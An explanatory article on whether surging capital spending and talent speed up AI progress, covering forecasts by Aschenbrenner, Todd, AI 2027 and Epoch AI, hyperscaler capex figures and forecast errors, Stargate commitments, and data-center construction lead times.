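# Capital investment and talent as accelerants of AI progress

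## The claim that money and people speed up AI

Capital and skilled labor are two of the main inputs to artificial intelligence (AI). Developers pay for chips, data centers, training data and staff, and they have raised that spending steeply since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Some forecasters see this as a reason to expect fast progress. In their view it could produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do almost any intellectual task at least as well as people, within years rather than decades. Stripped down, the argument runs:

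- Money buys computing power, data and researchers.
- These inputs make AI systems more capable.
- Spending on them is surging.
- So AI systems will improve faster.

The premises are plausible and have more than a decade of evidence behind them. The conclusion needs more care, because heavy spending can maintain the pace of progress without increasing it.

### Basic terms

Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets, which in AI are mainly data centers and their chips. The biggest spenders are the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data center holdings: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general AI models. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, while OpenAI and Anthropic have rented much of their computing from hyperscalers.

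AI labs rent compute, meaning computing power or the number of calculations done with it. Engineers count those calculations in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the output of one Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2024. Labs use compute for training, which adjusts a model's billions of numerical parameters to improve its outputs, and for inference, which is running the trained model, for example to answer customers.

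Methods improve as well as machines, and this algorithmic progress makes it possible to reach the same capability with less compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress. A lab that doubles its training compute while its methods become three times as efficient increases its effective compute sixfold.

Capability is harder to measure, and two measures are common. The time horizon, which the evaluation group METR popularized, is the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate, based on the time a skilled person would need. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, combines many benchmarks into a single scale.

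### Who makes the argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, gave the argument its best-known form in June 2024 with *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays. The opening essay, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, counts progress in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Aschenbrenner estimated that the compute used to train leading models had grown by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold, and that better algorithms had added about as much again. If both trends held for the four years after GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, they would bring another jump as large as the one from GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, to GPT-4, which did well on most high-school exams. Aschenbrenner argued that accepting this forecast required only believing that the trends would continue.

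Growth in both compute and algorithms depends on money. Moore's law, the long-run improvement of computer chips, delivered at best 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude per decade, so most of the growth in compute had to come from bigger budgets and chips designed for AI. Aschenbrenner conceded that algorithmic improvements get harder to find once researchers have made the easy ones, but argued that the labs' fast-growing investment in money and talent works against this.

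A later essay, *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, explains where the budgets would come from. Each generation of models earns revenue, which leads companies to build a larger cluster of chips to train the next generation. Companies have to order the next cluster well before the current one has paid for itself, so they invest ahead of revenue, and the cycle lasts only while each round of chips pays off. Aschenbrenner heads a $1.5 billion AI-focused hedge fund (Fortune, 2025), which gives him a financial interest in the argument's success, though it does not make the argument wrong.

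Benjamin Todd makes a version of this claim in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which 80,000 Hours published in March 2025 and updated in October 2026. 80,000 Hours is a careers-advice organization that encourages people to work on the risks of AI. Todd estimates that training compute has grown about fourfold a year and that better algorithms make it three times as effective each year, so effective compute grows twelvefold a year.

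Researchers play a larger part in this account. Todd argues that when a method starts to yield less, they notice and look for another. In 2024, while many observers were saying that progress from ever-larger models had stalled, labs turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Todd expects new methods to keep turning up as long as compute and talent keep growing. The history fits this view, but it is short, and a few well-timed discoveries cannot establish that the next one will also arrive on time.

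The third well-known statement is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. In *Compute Forecast*, which covers the scenario's hardware, Dean (2025) breaks the growth of the leading lab's compute into better chips (1.35-fold a year), more chips (1.65-fold) and a rising share of the world's stock for that lab (1.5-fold). Together they come to about 3.4-fold a year.

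### Keeping a trend going, or bending it

The weak version of the argument is that capability will keep rising at its existing rate as long as budgets and staffs keep growing. Epoch AI's *AI 2030*, for example, argues that investment, data, hardware and energy must all expand to keep compute on its current path, and that this expansion looks feasible until 2030. The strong version is that the surge in money and people increases the rate of progress, so that AI improves more next year than it did last year.

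The gap between them is wide because the existing trend already uses exponentially growing inputs. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) break the past decade's trend into three factors. Each year, compute per dollar improved about 1.5-fold, investment in hardware grew about 2.5-fold, and algorithms became about three times as efficient. Together, these factors multiplied effective compute by about 11 a year, which they round down to 10.

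Suppose, for illustration, that each tenfold rise in effective compute quadruples the time horizon. A lab starts by spending $1 billion a year on compute. Hardware and algorithms improve at the rates just given, and only spending varies.

| How spending changes | Spending in years 0 to 4 ($ billion) | Yearly growth of the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Stays flat | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.5-fold |
| Rises by $1.5 billion a year | 1, 2.5, 4, 5.5, 7 | 4.3-fold, then 3.3, 3.0 and 2.9 |
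| Rises 2.5-fold a year | 1, 2.5, 6.3, 15.6, 39 | 4.3-fold |
| Rises fourfold a year | 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 | 5.7-fold |

A lab that adds $1.5 billion to its budget every year sets a spending record each time, but its progress still slows. To keep progress steady, a lab that starts at $1 billion has to multiply its budget by 2.5 every year. In the fourth year, that takes about $23 billion of extra spending for the same proportional gain that $1.5 billion bought in the first. Speeding up progress costs far more. A lab that quadruples its budget every year spends $256 billion in the fourth year, compared with $39 billion for the lab that keeps a steady pace.

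If anything, the table overstates progress under slow spending, because it assumes algorithms improve threefold a year whatever the budget. In practice, researchers need compute to test their ideas. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) include this dependence in a model where new ideas also get harder to find. In that model, halving compute growth halves the growth of the time horizon. This result depends on their assumption that experiments, rather than research labor, limit algorithmic progress.

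Judged this way, most proponents make only the weak claim about money. Dean's 3.4-fold growth for the leading lab is, if anything, a little below the fourfold yearly growth that Genewein and colleagues report for the largest training runs of the past decade, though the two figures measure slightly different things. Epoch AI estimates that the total capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which is extremely fast but doesn't show that growth is accelerating.

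These forecasts predict acceleration mostly because they expect AI systems to do AI research. Aschenbrenner thought that millions of automated researchers could make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less, and *AI 2027* relies on the same step. Money matters here too, since it funds the development of models that can do this research and then the experiments they run. But someone skeptical of automated research could accept all of the forecasts' claims about budgets and still expect no acceleration.

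The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has since combined the opposing forces in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). In the model, slower growth in compute, labor and data slows AI progress, while automated research speeds it up. The group's forecast for the full automation of coding moved three to five years later, in large part because it now expects less help from AI before that milestone.

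The trend has already steepened once. Before 2024 the time horizon doubled about every seven months, and since then it has doubled about every four, according to 80,000 Hours. Todd credits reinforcement learning, which was not expensive to get working. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, spent only about $1 million worth of computing on that stage of its R1 model. Scaling the method up did take large budgets, so the episode partly supports the strong version of the claim. A new idea sped up progress, and money let labs exploit it quickly. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says progress to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically.

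### This decade or much later

Some proponents infer that if AGI does not arrive during the surge, it may take much longer. Aschenbrenner once thought it unreasonable to consider AGI more likely to arrive this decade than in any other. He changed his mind after deciding that forecasters should spread their uncertainty over orders of magnitude of effective compute instead of calendar years.

Suppose a forecaster knows only that AGI requires between zero and ten more orders of magnitude of effective compute, with every value equally likely. While effective compute grows tenfold a year, AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in any given year. If growth slows after five years to one order of magnitude every four years, the chance falls to 2.5 percent a year. Half of the total probability is then in the first five years and half in the next twenty.

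On this view, growth must slow because much of it comes from one-time gains. Developers once hesitated to spend a million dollars on a model and now plan clusters that cost tens of billions. A few more increases of that size would reach the limits of what companies and even national economies can afford. After that, Aschenbrenner reasoned, budgets could grow only about as fast as the economy, roughly 2 percent a year. Chip designers can switch from general-purpose to AI-specific designs only once, and a field that already employs most of the available technical talent cannot keep multiplying its staff. 80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon* says that progress at the present rate takes "an ever-expanding share of GDP and an ever-expanding research workforce".

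Estimates of when the squeeze will begin are close together. Todd places it around 2028 to 2032, and thinks that if growth in both compute and research staff slows dramatically, advances that used to take two years might take five to seven. *Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay, puts the limit of funding at about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. If funding does reach that limit, repeating this decade's growth in compute for pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, would take until about 2050. Epoch AI also expects a slowdown soon, because bigger projects take longer to build and investors facing uncertain returns will want to see results before they pay for the next step.

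The corollary is less certain than the arithmetic makes it look. It assumes that AGI is a matter of reaching some level of effective compute. Someone who thinks AGI needs a conceptual breakthrough has less reason to accept that, although more researchers and experiments should bring a breakthrough sooner too. The drop may also be gradual. Todd expects progress to tail off rather than stop, and allows that trillions of dollars in AI revenue could pay for a way around the shortages of chips and power. Rapid growth would then last longer, and the probability would be spread over more years.

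### From dollars to capability

Investment goes through several conversions before it produces a better model, and each has its own losses. Capex first has to become working data centers, and Aschenbrenner estimated that close to half of it goes to buildings, power, cooling and other things besides chips. Many kinds of user then share the finished capacity, which is counted in H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI, frontier labs do not get most of it, although their compute is growing faster than the industry's. Dean estimated that even Google and Meta devoted only about 30 percent of their AI compute to developing general AI at the end of 2024, and used most of the rest for recommendation systems. Labs also need compute to run inference for customers, and they use what is left for research, including experiments, synthetic data and training runs. Researchers combine this research compute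 with data and their own ideas, and the better methods they find multiply the training compute into effective compute. The last conversion, from effective compute to capability, is the least certain. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether exponential growth in effective compute produces linear growth in capability, exponential growth, or something in between.

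## How much has been spent, and what forecasters expected

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent $155 billion on capital expenditure in 2023. Their latest guidance to investors for 2026 is $720 billion to $740 billion. Charles Fitzgerald, an angel investor, has reviewed these budgets annually for a decade on the website Platformonomics. Most of the series below comes from his reviews because he counts the four companies' spending in much the same way each year.

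| Year | Capex ($ billion) | Growth | Excess over 2022 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 162 (with Oracle) | | |
| 2023 | 155 | roughly flat | about 0 |
| 2024 | 251 | 62% | 89 |
| 2025 | 416 | 66% | 254 |
| 2026 (guidance) | 720–740 | 73–78% | 558–578 |
| 2027 (analysts' consensus) | 1,040 | about 42% | 878 |

The 2023 figure is from Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), and the 2024 and 2025 figures are from Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*. All three cover calendar years and include equipment on finance leases, which work like buying in installments. The 2022 figure is a five-company total from Voronoi, a site that publishes data graphics. It includes Oracle, but this makes little difference because Oracle was still a small spender. In 2025 alone, Amazon and Microsoft each raised their capex by about as much as Oracle had spent in its history.

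The four companies' spending looks likely to fall within the 2026 range. They had spent more than $515 billion by the end of September, including $210 billion in the third quarter, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Another quarter at that level would bring the total into the range. Microsoft lowered its own figure from $175 billion to $170 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026).

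The companies don't publish how much of this spending is for AI, so the share has to be estimated. CreditSights, a credit research firm, estimated about 75 percent for 2026, which Silicon Canals translates into roughly $540 billion. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) counts all hyperscaler capex above the 2022 level as AI spending, because the bank's stock analysts believe that nearly all the growth since then has gone to AI. Applying that method to the table gives the last column, and an AI share of about 35 percent in 2024, 61 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in 2026. The two estimates for 2026 are close, though both depend on analysts' judgment. Amazon is the clearest reason not to count all capital spending as AI. Its cloud division accounted for $96.5 billion of the company's $134.7 billion in capital spending in 2025, and much of the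 rest went to warehouses, trucks and satellites.

By this rough measure, AI spending grew 2.9-fold in 2025 and 2.2-fold in 2026, an average of about 2.5-fold a year. Hardware investment grew at about that rate over the past decade, according to Genewein and colleagues, so the boom has roughly continued the old trend. The match is loose, because hyperscalers buy chips for many purposes besides training frontier models, and a different baseline year would change the numbers.

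Forecasts for 2027 are below that rate. According to 金融界's *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report on a note from the investment bank Jefferies, the consensus forecast for the four companies' 2027 capital spending was $1.04 trillion on November 5. That would be an increase of about $310 billion over 2026, almost exactly the same dollar increase as the year before. AI spending would then grow only about 1.5-fold. The companies have not yet given totals for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase.

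Analysts expect capex to level off after 2027, almost as soon as it passes $1 trillion a year, though their record gives some reason to doubt this. S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) puts their combined forecast for the four companies and Oracle at $5.3 trillion through 2030. Spending in 2026 and 2027 accounts for about $1.8 trillion of that, even without Oracle, which leaves less than $1.2 trillion a year for 2028 to 2030.

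### Why published totals differ

Published totals for capital spending in 2025 range from about $340 billion to nearly $500 billion, mostly because the sources use different definitions. For the third quarter, Goldman Sachs reported $106 billion, Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2025) reported $114 billion, and Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity* reported $142 billion.

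Totals for capital spending differ mainly because they cover different companies. Synergy counts about 20 hyperscalers. Many analysts add Oracle to the big four, and S&P Global Ratings also adds SpaceX. Its total for those six companies is more than $1.3 trillion by 2027, according to Gibson's *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027* (2026). TrendForce includes four Chinese companies (ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu) and forecasts $957 billion for 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion for 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Forecasts of $1 trillion, $1.3 trillion and $1.5 trillion for 2027 may therefore reflect much the same expectation.

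Microsoft made $29 billion of its $118 billion in capital investment in 2025 through finance leases, which counts of cash payments alone leave out. This omission may explain much of the gap between two 2025 totals for the same four companies. Fitzgerald's total is $416 billion, while Bloomberg's is $359 billion, as reported in Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026). Neither total includes ordinary data center rent, paid under operating leases. Epoch AI, which builds its own five-company series from regulatory filings, also leaves out operating leases and warns that this understates the companies' investment in capacity.

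Companies' financial years end in different months. Oracle's ends in May and Microsoft's in June, so the $45.2 billion that Microsoft reported for its "first quarter" is what it spent from July to September 2026. Adding up companies' annual figures can therefore mix spending from periods many months apart, which matters when quarterly spending almost doubles in a year.

Hyperscaler capex is a poor measure of AI investment in any one country. In August 2026, analysts expected US hyperscalers to spend $794 billion that year. Goldman's economists subtracted non-AI spending, added private and foreign companies, and tried to avoid counting leased equipment twice. They estimated AI investment at about $1 trillion worldwide, including $581 billion in the United States. The $794 billion figure therefore understated global AI investment by about $200 billion and overstated US investment by about the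 same amount. Goldman got similar totals from company profits and from government trade and investment data.

### Forecasts and outcomes

Nearly everyone who forecast the size of the boom guessed too low. The consensus for 2024 and 2025 below comes from Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest more than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025), and the one for January 2026 comes from The Next Web's *Big Tech’s AI spending is catching up with its cash flow* (2026), which cites Reuters. Dell'Oro, a market research firm, forecasts worldwide data center spending. Buckley's *Hyperscaler data center capex jumped 57% in 2025 as AI deployments accelerated* reports Dell'Oro's newer forecast. The trend line comes from Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*.

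| Date | Forecast | Outcome so far | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | Consensus: capex grows about 20% in 2024 | 62% | Total 26% too low |
| June 2024 | Aschenbrenner: about $500 billion of AI investment worldwide in 2026 | About $1 trillion | Half the outcome |
| August 2024 | Gary Marcus: AI bubble likely to collapse by the end of the year | Capex grew 66% in 2025 | Wrong direction |
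| Start of 2025 | Consensus: capex grows about 20% in 2025 | 66% | Total 28% too low |
| Early 2025 | Dell'Oro: data center capex passes $1 trillion in 2029 | Dell'Oro now expects this in 2026 | Three years too late |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027*: world AI compute grows about 2.2-fold a year | About 3.3-fold a year since 2022 | Too low if that trend has held |
| January 2026 | Consensus: $485 billion in 2026 | $720–740 billion | About a third too low |
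| Early 2026 | Epoch AI's trend line: $770 billion for five companies in 2026 | Consensus of $794 billion by August | About 3% too low |

Wall Street analysts kept wrongly assuming that capex growth was about to slow. In September 2025 they expected a "sharp deceleration" in the following quarter and in 2026, according to a Goldman note that Fortune (2025) reported. That December, with capex growing 75 percent a year, they expected the rate to drop to 25 percent by the end of 2026, but it was 84 percent in the third quarter of that year.

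The companies also underestimated their own spending. At the start of 2025, Amazon planned to spend $105 billion that year, Alphabet $75 billion and Meta $65 billion, according to *Big AI Spending Continues to Rise* (2025). They spent about $135 billion, $92 billion and $72 billion, so their combined plans were 18 percent less than they spent (slightly closer excluding Amazon's leases). Guidance for 2026 also rose, from about $640 billion in January. Analysts who base their forecasts on company guidance will be similarly cautious.

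Epoch AI made the most accurate forecast with the simplest method. It fitted a curve to capex since 2023, found growth of about 70 percent a year, and extended the curve by one year. It noted at the time that company statements and analysts both pointed to slower growth. One success doesn't make the curve reliable. Extended to 2030, it would put the five companies' combined capex above $6 trillion that year.

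Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* underestimated total investment, though its forecasts seemed wild to many readers in 2024. It projected that investment would pass $1 trillion a year by 2027, and by Goldman's estimate that happened a year earlier. The series' best-known projection, a single training cluster costing more than $1 trillion around 2030, can't be judged yet. The series also projected an intermediate cluster of about 10 million H100-equivalents around 2028. OpenAI's New Mexico campus, one of the largest sites under construction, should reach about 5.1 million in the last quarter of 2028, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. Companies have raised more money than Aschenbrenner expected, but they are spreading it over many sites and uses.

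The *AI 2027* figure combines Dean's growth rates for better chips and more chips, so it measures compute rather than dollars. The scenario's hardware forecast was, if anything, too slow, although many critics thought it had AI capabilities advancing too quickly.

Sceptics in 2024 claimed that AI wasn't earning enough to justify its cost, and that investors would soon notice and spending would fall. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of large language models, predicted when this would happen and was wrong. Jim Covello, who heads stock research at Goldman Sachs, was more careful, warning in mid-2024 that enthusiasm might fade if important uses didn't appear within 12 to 18 months. Spending kept rising, but Covello still thinks AI isn't earning enough to justify its cost. In Goldman Sachs' *The AI Investment Boom* (2026), he argues that the economics of AI have become more questionable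 over the past two years.

Sceptics might have felt vindicated once, in late 2024, when Microsoft slowed construction, abandoned gigawatts of data center leases and told investors that growth in its capital spending would slow. Microsoft reversed that guidance a quarter later.

If the consensus for 2027 is again a quarter to a third too low, the four companies will spend $1.4 trillion or more that year, enough for AI spending to keep more than doubling each year. Goldman's own strategists consider the consensus too conservative. Christopher Wood of Jefferies, however, thinks the capex race may peak in 2026 or at least pause, because lenders are becoming more nervous. A run of low forecasts is decent evidence that the next one is low too, but anyone who relies on that pattern will fail to predict a peak or pause.

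### Announcements, commitments and money spent

Many of the largest investment figures in the news are announcements or commitments, not spending. An announcement is a statement of intent, which a company can easily drop. A commitment is a contract, often for a building or a shipment of chips that doesn't exist yet. A company records capital expenditure (capex) when it buys the asset. The same dollar can pass through all three stages over several years, so adding the three figures together counts it more than once.

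Stargate shows how far apart the stages can be. OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle presented it at the White House in January 2025 as a plan to invest $500 billion over four years in American data centers for OpenAI, $100 billion of it immediately. Later that year, according to R&D World, OpenAI named five more US sites and gave the project's goal as 10 gigawatts of power. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

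Contracts followed, though most of the commitments are on other companies' balance sheets. Oracle owns the chips in New Mexico and OpenAI uses them. Vantage Data Centers is building another campus, Stargate Frontier, in Shackelford County, Texas. By early 2026 Oracle had $261 billion in commitments for leases that hadn't started, after a surge that coincided with a large cloud deal with OpenAI, according to Particle News. In August 2026, OpenAI also leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). That lease alone matches the power goal for the whole original project. Arrangements like these make Stargate hard to audit, because there is no single budget to compare with the $500 billion. Oracle's purchases are already included in five-company capex totals, so adding Stargate would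 count some of the money twice.

Much less is running. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the first campus, in Abilene, Texas, was already operating, but construction was continuing there in August 2026, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion*. The New Mexico site was under construction in September 2026. Frontier's power supplier received a permit for 2.6 gigawatts of gas engines only in November, according to Thomas's *Texas Clears the Way* (2026). Its earlier permit covered less than half of what the campus needs.

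Some plans have shrunk or moved. Oracle pulled back from expanding Abilene, and Microsoft and Meta were reportedly in talks to take capacity there. If such talks succeed, the site goes to another company instead of OpenAI, which is one reason a canceled project doesn't always reduce the industry's total compute. Candidates who favor restrictions on data centers won several races in the US elections of November 2026. OpenAI afterward discussed lowering its expectations for 2027 capacity, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026). Nearly two years after its announcement, Stargate is an enormous construction program, but most of it can't yet train or run a model.

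The $3 trillion that Bloomberg counted in October 2026 belongs to the middle stage. It is the sum of future payments that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have promised in contracts. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) divides it into $1.3 trillion for leases that haven't begun and $1.9 trillion for other orders, such as equipment and energy. Alphabet has committed more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. Meta has committed over $800 billion, a little under half of it for leases.

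Not all of the $3 trillion is extra AI spending. Some leases run for 30 years. If the average were 20, the $1.3 trillion in leases would come to $65 billion a year, less than a tenth of the four companies' capex in 2026. Equipment orders fall due sooner, but many will become capex that analysts already forecast for 2027 and 2028. The total also includes Meta's consumer hardware and payments for content at Alphabet and Amazon. 凤凰网's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), a Chinese account of the same count, adds that the total leaves out leases already running and existing debt, and that Microsoft's purchase figures date from June.

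The growth in commitments is more informative than the total. In February 2026 the rating agency Moody's counted $662 billion in leases yet to start at these five companies, according to Fortune (2026). Reuters' *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* (2026) put the figure at $1.09 trillion by early August, and by late October it was $1.3 trillion. Companies that expected to cut back soon would be unlikely to nearly double their future rent in eight months. These contracts make a sudden stop in 2027 less likely, and more expensive if it happens.

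### Compared with GDP and earlier booms

Goldman estimates that AI investment will equal 1.8 percent of US GDP in 2026 and 2.5 percent in 2027. It puts global AI investment at 0.9 and 1.3 percent of world GDP in the same years. Earlier general-purpose technologies attracted investment equal to 2 to 5 percent of GDP at their investment peaks, so AI is near the bottom of the historical range. In December 2025, Goldman calculated that hyperscalers would have to spend $700 billion in 2026 to match the telecom boom of the late 1990s, and they are on course to exceed that.

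AI investment has less room to grow within historical precedent than the gap between 1.8 and 5 percent of US GDP suggests. Closing that gap means multiplying investment by about 2.8, ignoring economic growth. If investment grows 2.5-fold a year, that would take little more than a year. At the slower pace analysts expect for 2027, it would take about three years.

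## From dollars to working chips

To turn money into computing power, a company has to secure a site with permits and electricity, put up a building, buy chips and get them running. Much of this work happens in parallel, so the slowest part determines when the data center opens, even if that part is cheap. For example, a data center with $20 billion worth of chips can't run them if it lacks a few transformers.

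Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt AI data center at $38 billion and its running costs at $0.9 billion a year. These figures come from a model of a typical site that a US hyperscaler owns, fills with Nvidia GB200 servers and powers from the grid. The model's inputs imply that roughly $24 billion of the up-front cost goes to servers and networking, and $14 billion to the building, cooling and electrical equipment.

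| Step | Typical time | Cost per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Land, permits and grid connection | Months to several years | Small, apart from electrical equipment |
| Building, cooling and electrical equipment | 1–2 years, or 2–3 for the largest sites | About $14 billion |
| Chip order, including packaging and memory | About 6 months, longer in a shortage | About $24 billion |
| Delivery, installation and start-up | A few weeks to 5 months | Included above |

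Permits are the hardest step to predict. Epoch AI reports that US federal environmental reviews took about 4.5 years on average between 2010 and 2018, but expects them to be less of an obstacle under the current government. Developers can save time by applying for permits before they have the money to build.

A factory makes the logic dies, which do the calculations, about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships. About eight weeks before shipment, a packaging plant joins the dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds them data. A lab that orders tens of thousands of chips usually waits about half a year for them.

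The last step, putting delivered chips to work, has become faster. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that its hardware took about three months to start earning money after delivery. By late 2025 this took only weeks. New buildings take longer. Epoch AI, which tracks construction by satellite, normally allows 150 days between a finished roof and the start of operation for fitting out the interior, installing servers and connecting the network.

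Because of these delays, chip sales run well ahead of usable compute. Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million of these were running if chips take one quarter to enter service, and about 12 million if they take two. When the stock triples every year, a six-month delay leaves about 40 percent of it not yet in service.

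### What $100 billion buys

At $38 billion per gigawatt, $100 billion buys about 2.6 gigawatts of data center capacity. OpenAI's data centers had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 0.9 million per gigawatt. With the same mix of chips, 2.6 gigawatts would hold about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

That mix included older chips, and newer ones do more computation with the same electricity. Colossus 2, which Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI) built in Memphis, runs on Nvidia's B200 and B300 chips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that by June 2026 the site had 1.1 million H100-equivalents on 946 megawatts and had cost $35.8 billion. OpenAI's New Mexico campus should hold 5.1 million H100-equivalents in late 2028, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives its planned capacity as 1,750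 megawatts.

| Chips | H100-equivalents per gigawatt | What $100 billion buys |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's mix, end of 2025 | 0.9 million | 2.3 million |
| Colossus 2, June 2026 | 1.2 million | 3.1 million |
| OpenAI's New Mexico campus, planned for late 2028 | 2.9 million | Up to 7.7 million |

The last figure is an upper limit, because it assumes that a gigawatt will still cost $38 billion, and recent chips have cost more than the ones they replaced. The first figure may be too low, because Epoch AI's cost model includes only the power that computing equipment uses, while OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts may also include cooling. A whole site typically needs 1.2 to 1.4 times as much power as its computers. If OpenAI's figure includes cooling, $100 billion would buy at least 2.8 million H100-equivalents of the same mix.

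H100-equivalents also measure only how fast a chip can calculate in theory, and customers pay for more than that. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Hyperscaler capex has grown about 70 percent a year, and the compute that a dollar buys has historically grown about 30 percent a year, so compute purchases grow about 2.2-fold a year (1.7 × 1.3). Epoch AI more recently estimated that compute per dollar has improved 49 percent a year since 2023, or 45 percent without adjusting for inflation. At either rate, purchases grow about 2.5-fold a year.

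The improvement was uneven. Compute per dollar barely rose until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that includes the GB200 and B300. Adding up Epoch AI's quarterly figures shows how money and better chips took turns:

| Year | Spending on AI chips (billions of 2025 dollars) | Growth in spending | Growth in compute per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
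| 2023 | 39 | | |
| 2024 | 120 | 3.1-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 2025 | 196 | 1.6-fold | 1.9-fold |

In 2025, better chips added more to the growth of compute than extra spending did, though the two are partly linked because chip sales help pay for designing the next generation. Someone who tracked only budgets would have missed the larger source of growth, and would have overestimated the next year's growth if chips then improved more slowly.

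### Do bigger projects take longer?

Lead time is the delay between deciding to build capacity and being able to use it. In 2025, Epoch AI argued that lead times lengthen as labs invest more, because larger plans run into slower constraints:

| Main constraint | A lab's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
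| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times. OpenAI probably had a little over $15 billion worth of compute at the time, and that amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but Epoch AI calculated that longer lead times would delay it to about 2035.

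Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes fewer than two tenfold steps, but the delays add up to five years. Investors wait for results from each round before paying for the next, and each round takes longer than the last. This argument applies to a lab's whole stock of compute, but the lab could keep enlarging its training runs for another year or two by giving them a bigger share.

Epoch AI thought the true increase in lead times might be half its estimate. As a counterexample, it cited xAI's first Colossus, which has more than 100,000 H100s and was built in 122 days, when a project of that size typically takes about two years. Investors might also learn to judge a model's commercial value before its release, in which case they wouldn't need to wait for each round to finish.

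Construction since then has mostly been faster than the table estimates. xAI began clearing land for Colossus 2 at the end of February 2025 and had the first 278,000 H100-equivalents running by October. The site reached 1.1 million in mid-June 2026, less than 16 months after work began, compared with the two to three years the table allows for such a project. xAI had a head start from an existing building next door. It also put gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get approval sooner.

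Other companies have also built quickly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* says that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. The lead-time study projected that Meta's Hyperion data center in Louisiana would be finished in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now projects 2028. The developer of OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, aimed for 1.2 gigawatts by 2026. In November the site had 824 megawatts of computing power, or roughly 1 to 1.15 gigawatts with cooling, so it was at most slightly late.

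Investors also haven't waited for results, as the study assumed they would. OpenAI's spending on compute has grown about threefold a year, faster than the 2.2-fold growth in the study's baseline. Companies can also start many sites at once, so ten one-gigawatt campuses need not take longer than one if there are enough chips, turbines and electricians for all of them.

Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3-fold a year. Colossus 1 held the record in September 2024 with 100,000 H100-equivalents, and Colossus 2 took it in mid-2026 with 1.1 million. The record for electrical capacity doubled more slowly, every ten months, because chips came to do more computation per watt.

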